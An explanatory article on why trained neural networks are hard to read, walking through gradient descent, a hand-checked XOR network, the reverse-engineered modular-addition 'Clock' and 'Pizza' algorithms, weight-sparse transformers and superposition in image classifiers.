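# Deep learning as code that people cannot fully read, and the limits of human understanding

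## How training writes a program that no person wrote

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by training neural networks on examples. It produced most of what people now call AI, including chatbots and image generators. To make a program that recognises handwritten digits, for example, an engineer collects tens of thousands of labelled images instead of writing rules about loops and strokes. The engineer then sets up a program full of random numbers and runs a procedure that keeps adjusting them until the program labels most of the images correctly. The finished program runs like any other software, but it consists almost entirely of numbers that nobody chose. Researchers disagree about how far a person can read it. Some hold that nobody understands such programs, while others reply that the supposed mystery is a confusion, since anyone with access to the file can see every number.

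### What a network is and how training sets its weights

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs by repeated multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps. The inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The network's basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and changes negative ones to zero. Without the non-linear function, many layers of neurons would be equivalent to a single round of multiplication and addition.

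Engineers choose a network's architecture, which is how many neurons it has, how they are arranged in layers, and which connect to which. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights. It also sets the biases, so for most purposes they count as weights too. The architecture and weights together make up the learned program, the computation that the trained network carries out. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, can have billions or even trillions of weights, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why language models are so hard to understand* (2025).

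To set the weights, engineers need a score. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the standard account. A loss function compares the network's output with the right answer and returns a number that grows as the match gets worse; a common one squares the difference. For each weight, the training software works out the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that one weight moved a little and everything else stayed put. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

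new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The full list of slopes, one per weight, is called the gradient, and the procedure is called gradient descent.

Suppose a network has a single weight w and outputs w times its input. Its one training example has input 2 and correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is (6 − 2)² = 16, and the slope of the loss with respect to w is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the first step raises w by 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step raises w to 2.28, and later steps get smaller as w approaches 3, a value that no person wrote into the program.

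The rule is the same for a billion weights, and the software repeats it over many examples for many steps. Nobody needs to look at a weight during training or afterwards, when the engineers test the network on examples they held back. They accept the network if it does well, and otherwise they change the settings and train again.

### Three things that people call "the code"

Arguments about whether anyone can read an AI system's code often go wrong because "code" can mean the training script, the weights, or source code that the system itself writes.

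The training script is ordinary software, and it can be short. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, published microgpt, a small language model that makes up names. Julio's *Demystifying AI* describes it as a single Python file of about 200 lines that trains and runs the model without any outside machine learning library. Larger systems have more files, but they are ordinary software too. Hua and Raley's *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023) reads the published source of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, much as a literary scholar reads a text. The folder holds five Python files. One defines the network, and the others do jobs such as turning text into numbers and back, or taking a prompt from the user. Their functions have names that match what they do, such as encode and decode. The file that defines the network is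 harder to read because it is dense with mathematics, but a programmer wrote it and another programmer can follow it.

What the model has learned about English, or about names, is in its weights, which the script produces when it runs, and not in this text. Even microgpt, a toy model, has 4,192 weights, about twenty for every line of the script. Hua and Raley were answering the scholar Adrian Mackenzie, who had argued that what machine learners write "cannot be read textually or procedurally as programs might be read". They show that a good part of a deep learning system can be read in the usual way, but the part they read is the Python, and Mackenzie's remark still applies to the weights.

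When someone asks a language model for a web page or a sorting routine, it writes ordinary source code in a language such as Python or JavaScript. A person who knows the language can review that code line by line, even though nobody can read the program that produced it.

### Software 2.0

The best-known way of thinking about the weights also comes from Karpathy, in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. Software 1.0 is code that programmers write by hand. In Software 2.0, the programmer states a goal, such as fitting a set of labelled examples or winning at Go, and sketches an architecture, and a search procedure fills in the weights. In this analogy, the dataset and architecture are the source code, training is the compiler that turns source code into machine instructions, and the weights are the compiled binary. People do not write the weights by hand because there are so many of them and because,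 in Karpathy's words, "coding directly in weights is kind of hard (I tried)".

The comparison helps explain how people work with networks. When a network fails on some rare case, engineers add labelled examples of that case and train it again, rather than editing the weights by hand. Karpathy also noted that the finished networks work well but that it is very hard to tell how. He expected people in many fields to have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understood and a 99% accurate one they did not. *Wasted large language models* (2026), a paper on the environmental impact of these systems, still uses his vocabulary to explain that training produces low-level instructions for multiplying and adding numbers. Karpathy has since added the term Software 3.0, which according to *What's Software 3.0?* (2025) means prompting a language model in plain language.

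The comparison between training and compiling is weak in one respect, because a compiler must preserve what its source specifies for every input, while a dataset specifies only what should happen on the inputs it lists. *Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on interpreting networks, also treats learning as a compiler, but one whose source "never existed as text at all". The essay objects to inferring "can't understand" from "can't author". Engineers who have lost the source of an ordinary program run a decompiler on the binary, so a missing source makes a program hard to read but not impossible.

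### A network small enough to check by hand

A very small network is enough to show what the compiled form leaves out. Its task is to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. This function is called exclusive or (XOR), and *Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025) presents it as the textbook example of a task that no linear model can do. A linear model computes a·x1 + b·x2 + c, so its outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). XOR requires the first sum to be 0 and the second to be 2.

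Two neurons between input and output solve it:

first unit = ReLU(x1 + x2)

second unit = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = 1 × first unit − 2 × second unit

The first unit counts how many inputs are on. The second stays at zero unless both are on, in which case its output weight of −2 cancels the count.

If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 3 and divide its output weight by 3, the unit becomes ReLU(3·x1 + 3·x2) and its output weight becomes 1/3. Because ReLU(3z) equals 3 × ReLU(z), the two changes cancel.

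| x1, x2 | First unit | Second unit | Output | First unit, rescaled | Output, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The network still computes the same function with the new weights, for these four inputs and all others. Any positive factor would work in place of 3, so infinitely many sets of weights give this function. Swapping the two units along with their connections gives more such sets. A layer of 32 neurons can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

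The rescaled network's file contains the numbers 3, 3, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1/3 and −2, and nothing about the 3s suggests counting. In Python the same function on these inputs is one line, `return x1 + x2 == 1`, and a programmer would give it a name such as `exactly_one_on` and perhaps a comment about why somebody wanted it. Weights come with no names, comments or modules (separate parts with a declared job), and layers group them only by position. Neither weights nor Python code has a canonical form, a standard version to which all the equivalent ones reduce. But a programmer picks a version for somebody to read, while gradient descent has no preference for readable weights.

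In Karpathy's comparison, the same four-row dataset can also have more than one correct "binary". The network ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) gets all four rows right, but it measures the gap between the inputs instead of counting. The two networks are different programs, because for the input (0.5, 0.5) the counting network outputs 1 and the gap network outputs 0.

Networks of practical size also lack a fixed form. In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short programs that edit the weights of a trained image classifier, for instance to make it handle noisy pictures better. They then tested the edits on five more networks of the same design, which had started training from different random numbers. Copying the numerical changes to these networks brought negligible gains. When the programs were rerun to measure each new network and calculate new changes for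 it, they kept 83% to 110% of the original gain on average. Evidently, the weight at a given position in the file does not do the same job in each network.

### Weights written on purpose

The XOR weights above were designed by hand, without any training. *Chapter 11*, a university course text on multi-layer networks, notes that people could already do this in 1969 if they knew the target function, but they lacked a broadly effective way to find the weights automatically. Once they had one, people stopped designing weights by hand. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) observes that no one programs networks directly, and offers a small programming language, Cajal, whose programs compile to neurons.

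Since then language models have begun to do what Karpathy found hard. In November 2026 researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could write out the weights of a working network in a single reply, with no tools. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. The network plays a miniature version of the video game Breakout. Astra set only 815 of its 20,486 weights to anything but zero, whereas a network trained on the game in the usual way uses nearly all its weights, and a typical one is around 0.08. Two language models, working separately and without running the network, translated it back into Python, and both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tried. The method is simple. Two units register the ball's direction,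 another four compute where it will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

Weights cannot be the only reason a program is hard to read, because a program that began as a design stays readable in weights, given enough patience or a good decompiler. But there has to be a design, and nobody has a short list of rules for a task like classifying handwritten digits. Astra's weights for that task got 49.6% of test images right, while comparing each image with the average picture of each digit got 82% and training got 96.7%. Digits were the only such task the team tried, but people turn to training for tasks of this sort, which is probably a large part of why trained weights are hard to read. Astra could only partly read them itself. From the weights of a network trained on Whac-A-Mole, it recovered the nine holes and their layout, but it mistook the action that whacks the mole for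 one the player avoids.

### Whether this is programming, and whether the box is black

In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, Petricek (2020) asked whether a trained network is a program in the same sense as one that somebody typed. Petricek used a test from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that a concept is nothing more than the operations people perform with it. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are two concepts. Petricek therefore compared what people do with the two sorts of program. Running them is much the same, since in both cases a machine follows instructions one after another. Making them is plainly different, and so is verifying them. With enough work, people can prove that an ordinary program meets its specification, but for a network they can check the arithmetic and prove hardly anything about what it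 achieves.

Petricek's most telling contrast between ordinary programs and weights is in how people can understand them. A large ordinary program may baffle any one reader, but some programmer chose each line and constant and knows, or once knew, why. Explaining a single weight would require going back through the entire training process. Petricek doubted that any operations for making, understanding and checking programs would soon work the same way for both. His test does allow the answer to change as tools improve, and in one limited case, the decompiled Breakout network, a way of understanding programs now works on weights, although a designed network like this one is the easy case.

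*Bigger than a Blackbox*, Hill's 2023 post for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, disputes Matt Welsh's claim in the same magazine that "nobody actually understands how large AI models work". Hill asked what it would mean to understand one. Hill saw no reason to expect a network that recognises dogs to contain a unit for wet noses, so failing to find one does not make the network mysterious. People may not recognise dogs by the features they mention when asked, and familiar categories change over time. Western societies, for example, once sorted personalities by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm. Hill called the network a "complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box", because its contents are fully open to view even though they do not fit familiar concepts.

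*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) calls talk of black boxes "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". It argues that people know the structure of neural networks because they built them, and that they also know what the networks are for and what function they are supposed to approximate. It says unpredictable behaviour doesn't count against this knowledge, since pendulums and databases also behave in ways that nobody can predict.

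Both replies are right about access, since everything in the XOR network was visible, including the 3s. But people only chose the task and designed the architecture and training script. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses, and the machinery that runs the algorithm. People know a trained network's task and machinery, but nobody specified its algorithm, which can vary while the other two stay fixed, as it does between the network that counts and the network that measures a gap. So which algorithm a network uses is a real question with an answer, and that answer is not on Guest and colleagues' list of things already known. Hill's warning still applies, because the algorithm in the weights may not divide into parts that people have names for.

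### Opacity of learning and opacity of the learned program

A process is opaque to a person who does not or cannot know its relevant steps. Stein and Raidl distinguish the opacity of training from the opacity of the program it produces. The first, which they call learning opacity, is a failure to understand how the weights developed. The second, prediction opacity, is a failure to know what the finished weights compute and which patterns in the world they draw on.

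Learning opacity remains even with full access to the training process. As Stein and Raidl point out, an engineer with the script, the settings and the data has a complete and exact description of the process, yet still cannot predict what many choices will do. They cite an experiment in which two ways of drawing the initial random weights differed in a single parameter. One produced a working network, while training with the other never converged. Part of the explanation is that the slope the update rule uses for each weight depends on the current values of the others. Changing one weight can therefore change the slopes for all of them at the next step, so one cannot trace any weight's history separately.

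Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. We can check the table for the XOR weights without knowing whether they came from training, a textbook or a lucky guess. A company could also record every weight at every step of training and still have no idea what the trained network computes.

### Correlational, causal and symbolic

People who argue about what a program has learned often describe its processes as correlational, causal or symbolic. A process is correlational if it uses which things tend to occur together, like a person who expects rain because the barometer has fallen. It is causal if it uses what would change under an intervention, like a person who knows that pushing the barometer's needle down by hand will not bring rain. It is symbolic if it applies explicit rules to explicit symbols, as a schoolchild does in long division.

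Training of the kind described above starts from correlations. The examples record which inputs went with which answers, and the loss falls whenever the weights fit those examples better. The learned program can still do more than track correlations, as the XOR case shows. The dataset there is only four inputs paired with their answers, and one way to fit it is to count the ones in each input.

It is harder to say whether such a network is symbolic. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in the 1980s that knowledge spread over many numerical connections lacks the variables that symbolic programs use and a means of binding values to them. *Reading Made-Up Minds* claims that researchers keep finding this machinery inside language models, and reports an experiment of its own. A model was told that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, and it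 answered correctly about both her belief and the cup. By altering one small part of the model's internal state, the experimenter could switch it between Anna's belief and the fact without changing the stored colour. If such findings hold up, some learned programs are symbolic and others perhaps are not, and knowing that gradient descent produced the weights is not enough to tell which.

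## A small network that adds on a clock face: a learned program read in full

Language models could translate the Breakout network back into Python because another language model had designed it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) recovered the algorithm that training had put into the weights of a network nobody had designed. Their work is a standard example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's algorithm from its weights and activations.

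The network's task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. People add modulo 12 when they work out that eight hours after 9 o'clock is 5 o'clock.

The network is a small transformer, the architecture that chatbots also use. It reads a, b and an equals sign as three tokens, the units of text that a transformer takes in. An embedding table turns each token into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer then mixes the lists for a and b in proportions that depend on the values of a and b, and 512 ReLU neurons process the result. The network outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers and picks the one with the highest score. Each of the 113 possible input numbers is a separate label, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes after 4.

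### Addition as rotation

The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. Nanda and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The embedding table turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency. The cosine and sine are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and raising a number by 1 moves its point k/113 of a full turn.

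2. The attention layer and the neurons combine these coordinates into the coordinates of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower if it is not.

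4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

No step deals with the remainder separately, because a sum that passes 113 simply continues round the circle.

A circle of seven numbers is small enough to work through by hand. Take a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 after dividing by 7. At k = 1 the number 3 sits at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97). The two identities turn these into (0.62, 0.78), which is where 1 sits. So the candidate 1 gets a score of 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 still get 0.62. Adding more frequencies separates them:

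| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 1 and 2 together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The gap between the right answer and the best wrong one grows from 0.38 with one frequency to 1.60 with two and 3.50 with three.

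With 113 numbers the points are much closer together, and at any single frequency some wrong answers score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, those wrong answers are the two that are 8 away from the right one, but they score −0.990 at frequency 35. Answers that are 16 away score high at both frequencies (0.99 and 0.96), but frequency 52 lowers their total with a score of −0.65.

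### The evidence for this reading

Nanda and colleagues noticed that nearly everything in the network was periodic, so they applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Of the 56 possible frequencies, only six had a significant magnitude in the embedding table, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the scores could be written as a combination of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55%. Most of the neurons also specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in their activations.

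A pattern in the weights may not affect the network's output, so the team also ran ablations, removing or replacing parts of the network and measuring the effect. When they replaced those 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. What the explanation left out was therefore mostly noise that made the network slightly worse.

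The team trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. The same method of reading therefore works on each network, but a reader has to find the frequencies again for each one.

The explanation still doesn't cover every weight. The other 79 neurons fit a single frequency less well, and the cosine formula explains 95% of the variation in the scores. The team also says that the analysis took a great deal of manual effort, even for a network with one layer and one task.

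### One set of examples, two different programs

There are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and the network trained on 30% of them, or about 3,800. After about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training examples), it had memorised these pairs, but it kept getting most of the others wrong for thousands more epochs. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

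Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could measure how much each earlier version relied on those frequencies. They found that the circular algorithm had grown gradually from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, while accuracy on new pairs barely changed. Accuracy jumped afterwards, when the memorised answers faded from the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, calls grokking the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely.

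The network answered every training example correctly at both epoch 1,400 and epoch 14,000, but in between it had switched from recalling memorised pairs to calculating the answers. Both methods fit the training examples perfectly, so the examples alone could not explain the switch. It came from weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The circular algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay gradually pushed the network towards it. Without weight decay or something similar, the team's networks never made this switch.

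As with XOR, a statistical training signal produced an exact rule. The network was scored on how well it matched about 3,800 answers, and it eventually learned a rule that is exact for all 12,769 pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, separates the question of whether an efficient solution exists, which mathematics can show in advance, from the question of whether a given architecture and training procedure will find it, which depends on the path that training takes.

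A high score on the training examples is not evidence that a network has learned a rule, because the memorising network also had one. Tests on new pairs can tell these two programs apart, but not two programs that both generalise.

The learned rule is also not quite what people mean by knowing how to add. The network does not use digits or carry, and its embedding table has no row for 113 or 200. The rule works on coordinates, so it is not obviously symbolic either.

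### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and asked whether other networks would learn it. They trained two versions of the transformer on addition modulo 59, a standard one and one whose attention layer they fixed so that it always mixed the two inputs equally.

This matters because the identities in step 2 multiply a function of a by a function of b. An ordinary attention layer can do that, since it multiplies what it copies by a proportion that also depends on the inputs. With attention fixed, the layer can only average the two points, which puts the result inside the circle instead of on it.

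On the seven-number circle, four pairs add up to 1: 0 and 1, 2 and 6, 3 and 5, and 4 with itself. At k = 1, their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza because the regions around the lines look like slices. It needs absolute values instead of multiplication, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as they did in the XOR network that measured a gap.

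The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. If a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Its score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

At k = 1, the right answer scores 1 for 4 + 4 but only 0.22 for 2 + 6, while the Clock gives it 1 for both sums.

The network with fixed attention showed this dependence on a − b. When the team kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with that one circle and 91.4% with three, because pairs of numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The Clock formula fitted the standard network better. The team could shift networks towards the Clock by strengthening attention, or towards the Pizza by making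 the network wider. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the team left for later study.

### Later revisions

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two networks work differently. They took the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together, instead of one neuron at a time. In the supposed Clock they found the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the versions with fixed and ordinary attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.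 A network that receives its two inputs side by side, without adding them, forms a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) instead, but the disc is a flattened version of that torus.

If the same is true of the network that Nanda and colleagues read, most of their account still holds, including the circles, the key frequencies and the final scoring. Step 2 would change, because the attention layer would mostly add the two points together and the neurons would do the multiplying. The original ablations could easily have missed this, because they mainly tested the neurons' output and not how the neurons computed it.

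How could neurons that only add and apply ReLU multiply anything? He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give an answer for a simpler network without attention. For their proofs they replaced ReLU with squaring, which makes the algebra easier to follow. Suppose a neuron's total is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)

where φ is an offset that differs from neuron to neuron. Squaring the total produces a term with cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), which contains the angle of the sum. In their trained ReLU networks, He and colleagues found that each neuron's output weights follow a wave whose offset is also 2φ. Multiplying the two waves gives the score that the network needs, cos(w(a + b − c)), plus some unwanted terms that still depend on φ. The offsets are spread evenly around the circle, so the unwanted terms cancel when the network adds up all its neurons. He and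 colleagues compare this to a majority vote, in which each voter is unreliable but the errors balance out.

They also explain where the frequencies come from. At the start of training, every neuron contains a random mixture of frequencies. In each neuron, the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned grows fastest and crowds out the others. That would explain why the frequencies Nanda and colleagues found differed from run to run.

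McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for what all these networks have in common. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which allows one large remainder problem to be replaced with several small ones. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 cannot be broken up in this way, but each frequency still narrows down the answer approximately. Frequency 14 gives high scores to the right answer and the numbers 8 or 16 away from it, while frequency 35 gives high scores to the right answer and the numbers 42 away, so only the right answer scores well at every frequency.

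McCracken and colleagues present the Clock and the Pizza as two ways to carry out this plan. They prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed that pattern. They could not explain why a simple one-layer network uses every available frequency, while a network with an added layer or a trainable embedding table uses only a handful.

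In the newest work, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 31 using different rules for updating the weights. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based algorithm, and the team did not find the Pizza algorithm. It may be absent because these networks receive the two inputs side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had found no dependence on a − b in networks of that kind. But the number of neurons involved in the computation varied greatly. By one measure, it was 154 of the 256 in a layer under a standard procedure and 254 when the team equalised the size of the training signal that each neuron received.

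How many algorithms these networks use depends partly on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Two programmers can implement the same search method with different data structures, and most people would still say they used the same method. But the disagreement is also factual, because Zhong et al. and Moisescu-Pareja et al. make incompatible claims about what enters the neurons, and researchers can check those claims against the weights. The correction took more than two years to appear, even though this is one of the most closely studied tasks in the field.

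### Turning an explanation into a proof

Ablation results are usually averages over many inputs, and an average can hide parts of the network that nobody has explained. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test, in which researchers use the explanation to prove that the network reaches a certain accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in general terms. Researchers write a checking program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. A good explanation should make that minimum high and the checking quick.

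Running a small network on every input proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. For addition modulo 113, this takes 12,769 runs. An explanation is useful if it lets the checker skip some of this work. For instance, if the scores depended only on a + b, the checker could treat 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 as one case. But the cosine formula explains only 95% of the variation in the scores, so the checker would also have to bound the most harm that the remaining 5% could do to any answer. Testing the same incomplete explanation by ablation may not require this bound.

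Gross and colleagues tried the method on small transformers that pick out the largest of several numbers. Proofs that drew on more understanding were shorter. The team also found that it could use the tightness of the guarantee to grade how faithfully an explanation described the process that produced the output.

The main obstacle was what they call structureless errors, small deviations from the ideal algorithm that follow no pattern. A proof has to allow for all of these errors worsening the result at once, and the allowance grows as the errors pass from one part of the network to the next. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that the network is noisy. The transformers in this test also had attention layers but none of the ordinary neurons that perform much of the computation in modular addition, so they were an easier case in that respect.

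### Training a network to be readable

Researchers could read the addition network partly because training happened to leave a tidy pattern in it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make training produce tidier networks. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every block of weights and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes training less likely to spread one concept across many neurons.

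The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of connected parts that could still do it when every other part was stuck at its average activation. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections and works in two steps:

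1. Near the start of the model, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

2. Later, an attention head (one of the units that copy information between positions in the text) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching mark.

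When the team removed only the parts in such circuits and left the rest of the model alone, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

They also used a circuit to predict mistakes. In a task about closing nested lists, the model estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If that is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the ablations alone, because the prediction was about inputs that had not been used to find the circuit.

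The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. But a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models can have smaller circuits and make better predictions, but the team had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. It expects that sparse models will probably never match the most capable models.

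Even at this size, Gao and colleagues needed about a working day to interpret each of three circuits in detail, and they had chosen those circuits because they looked simple. Harder tasks still produced neurons that served several functions. The team also acknowledges that holding parts at their average is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful. As a possible way around the inefficiency, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

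A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tests whether single weights can be explained independently of any particular task, since one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each. The sparse models tested included one from OpenAI's work. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models had such an explanation, but most weights in ordinary dense models did not.

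## The neuron that responds to cats and cars: whether a network's parts have readable meanings

OpenAI's sparse transformers were easier to read because training had forced nearly all of their weights to zero. InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, was an early test case for reading an ordinary network, trained without that constraint, part by part. It has about seven million weights and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, more than a hundred of which are dog breeds. Researchers who studied it helped persuade much of the field that single neurons often have no readable meaning, but in October 2026 one of them announced that they had misread the network.

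### A car detector and where it leads

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the neurons of InceptionV1 at OpenAI. They looked at the photographs that activated a neuron most, generated images that activated it even more, and read the weights that connected it to the previous layer. Many neurons had plain meanings. Early ones respond to edges and curves, and later ones to wheels, windows or the heads of dogs.

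The team could read some of the connections too. One neuron in the middle of the network responds to cars, and it takes input from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. Each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each of several neighbouring positions in the image. The weights for windows are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom, and the weights for wheels are the reverse. So the car neuron responds to windows above wheels, which is roughly how a person would describe a car.

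Other parts of the network were harder to understand. A neuron in a later layer responded strongly both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The neuron that detected only cars was also puzzling, because it fed a set of neurons in the next layer that mostly responded to dogs. The team thought this saved space. A dog and a car seldom appear in the same spot in a photograph, so the network could store "car" as a pattern across several dog neurons, recover it later, and use the freed neuron for something else.

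If networks generally work like this, naming a network's neurons does little to help a reader understand the network. A strong weight leading out of the cat-and-car neuron might be there because of its response to cats, its response to cars, or both.

### Five features in two numbers

The idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions, is known as superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training can produce it. Their toy network takes a list of features x, squeezes it into a shorter list by multiplying it by a table of weights W, and then tries to rebuild the original:

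output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of biases. With five features and only two numbers in the middle, each feature gets an arrow on a plane. If all the features are usually present, training keeps the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. If each feature is rare, training keeps all five and spaces their arrows 72 degrees apart around a circle.

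The overlap between two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. For neighbours this is 0.31, and for arrows two places apart it is −0.81. So when feature 1 is on by itself, its two neighbours each come out at 0.31 although they are off. A bias of −0.31 removes this interference, as long as not too much is on at once:

| Features that are on | Rebuilt values before the bias | Output with a bias of −0.31 |
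|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The first row's output is right but too small, which slightly longer arrows would fix. The last row is badly wrong, because features 1 and 3 are on but the output contains only feature 2, which lies between them. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. It lets the network represent five features with two numbers, but each number is polysemantic. The horizontal coordinate, for example, changes with all five features.

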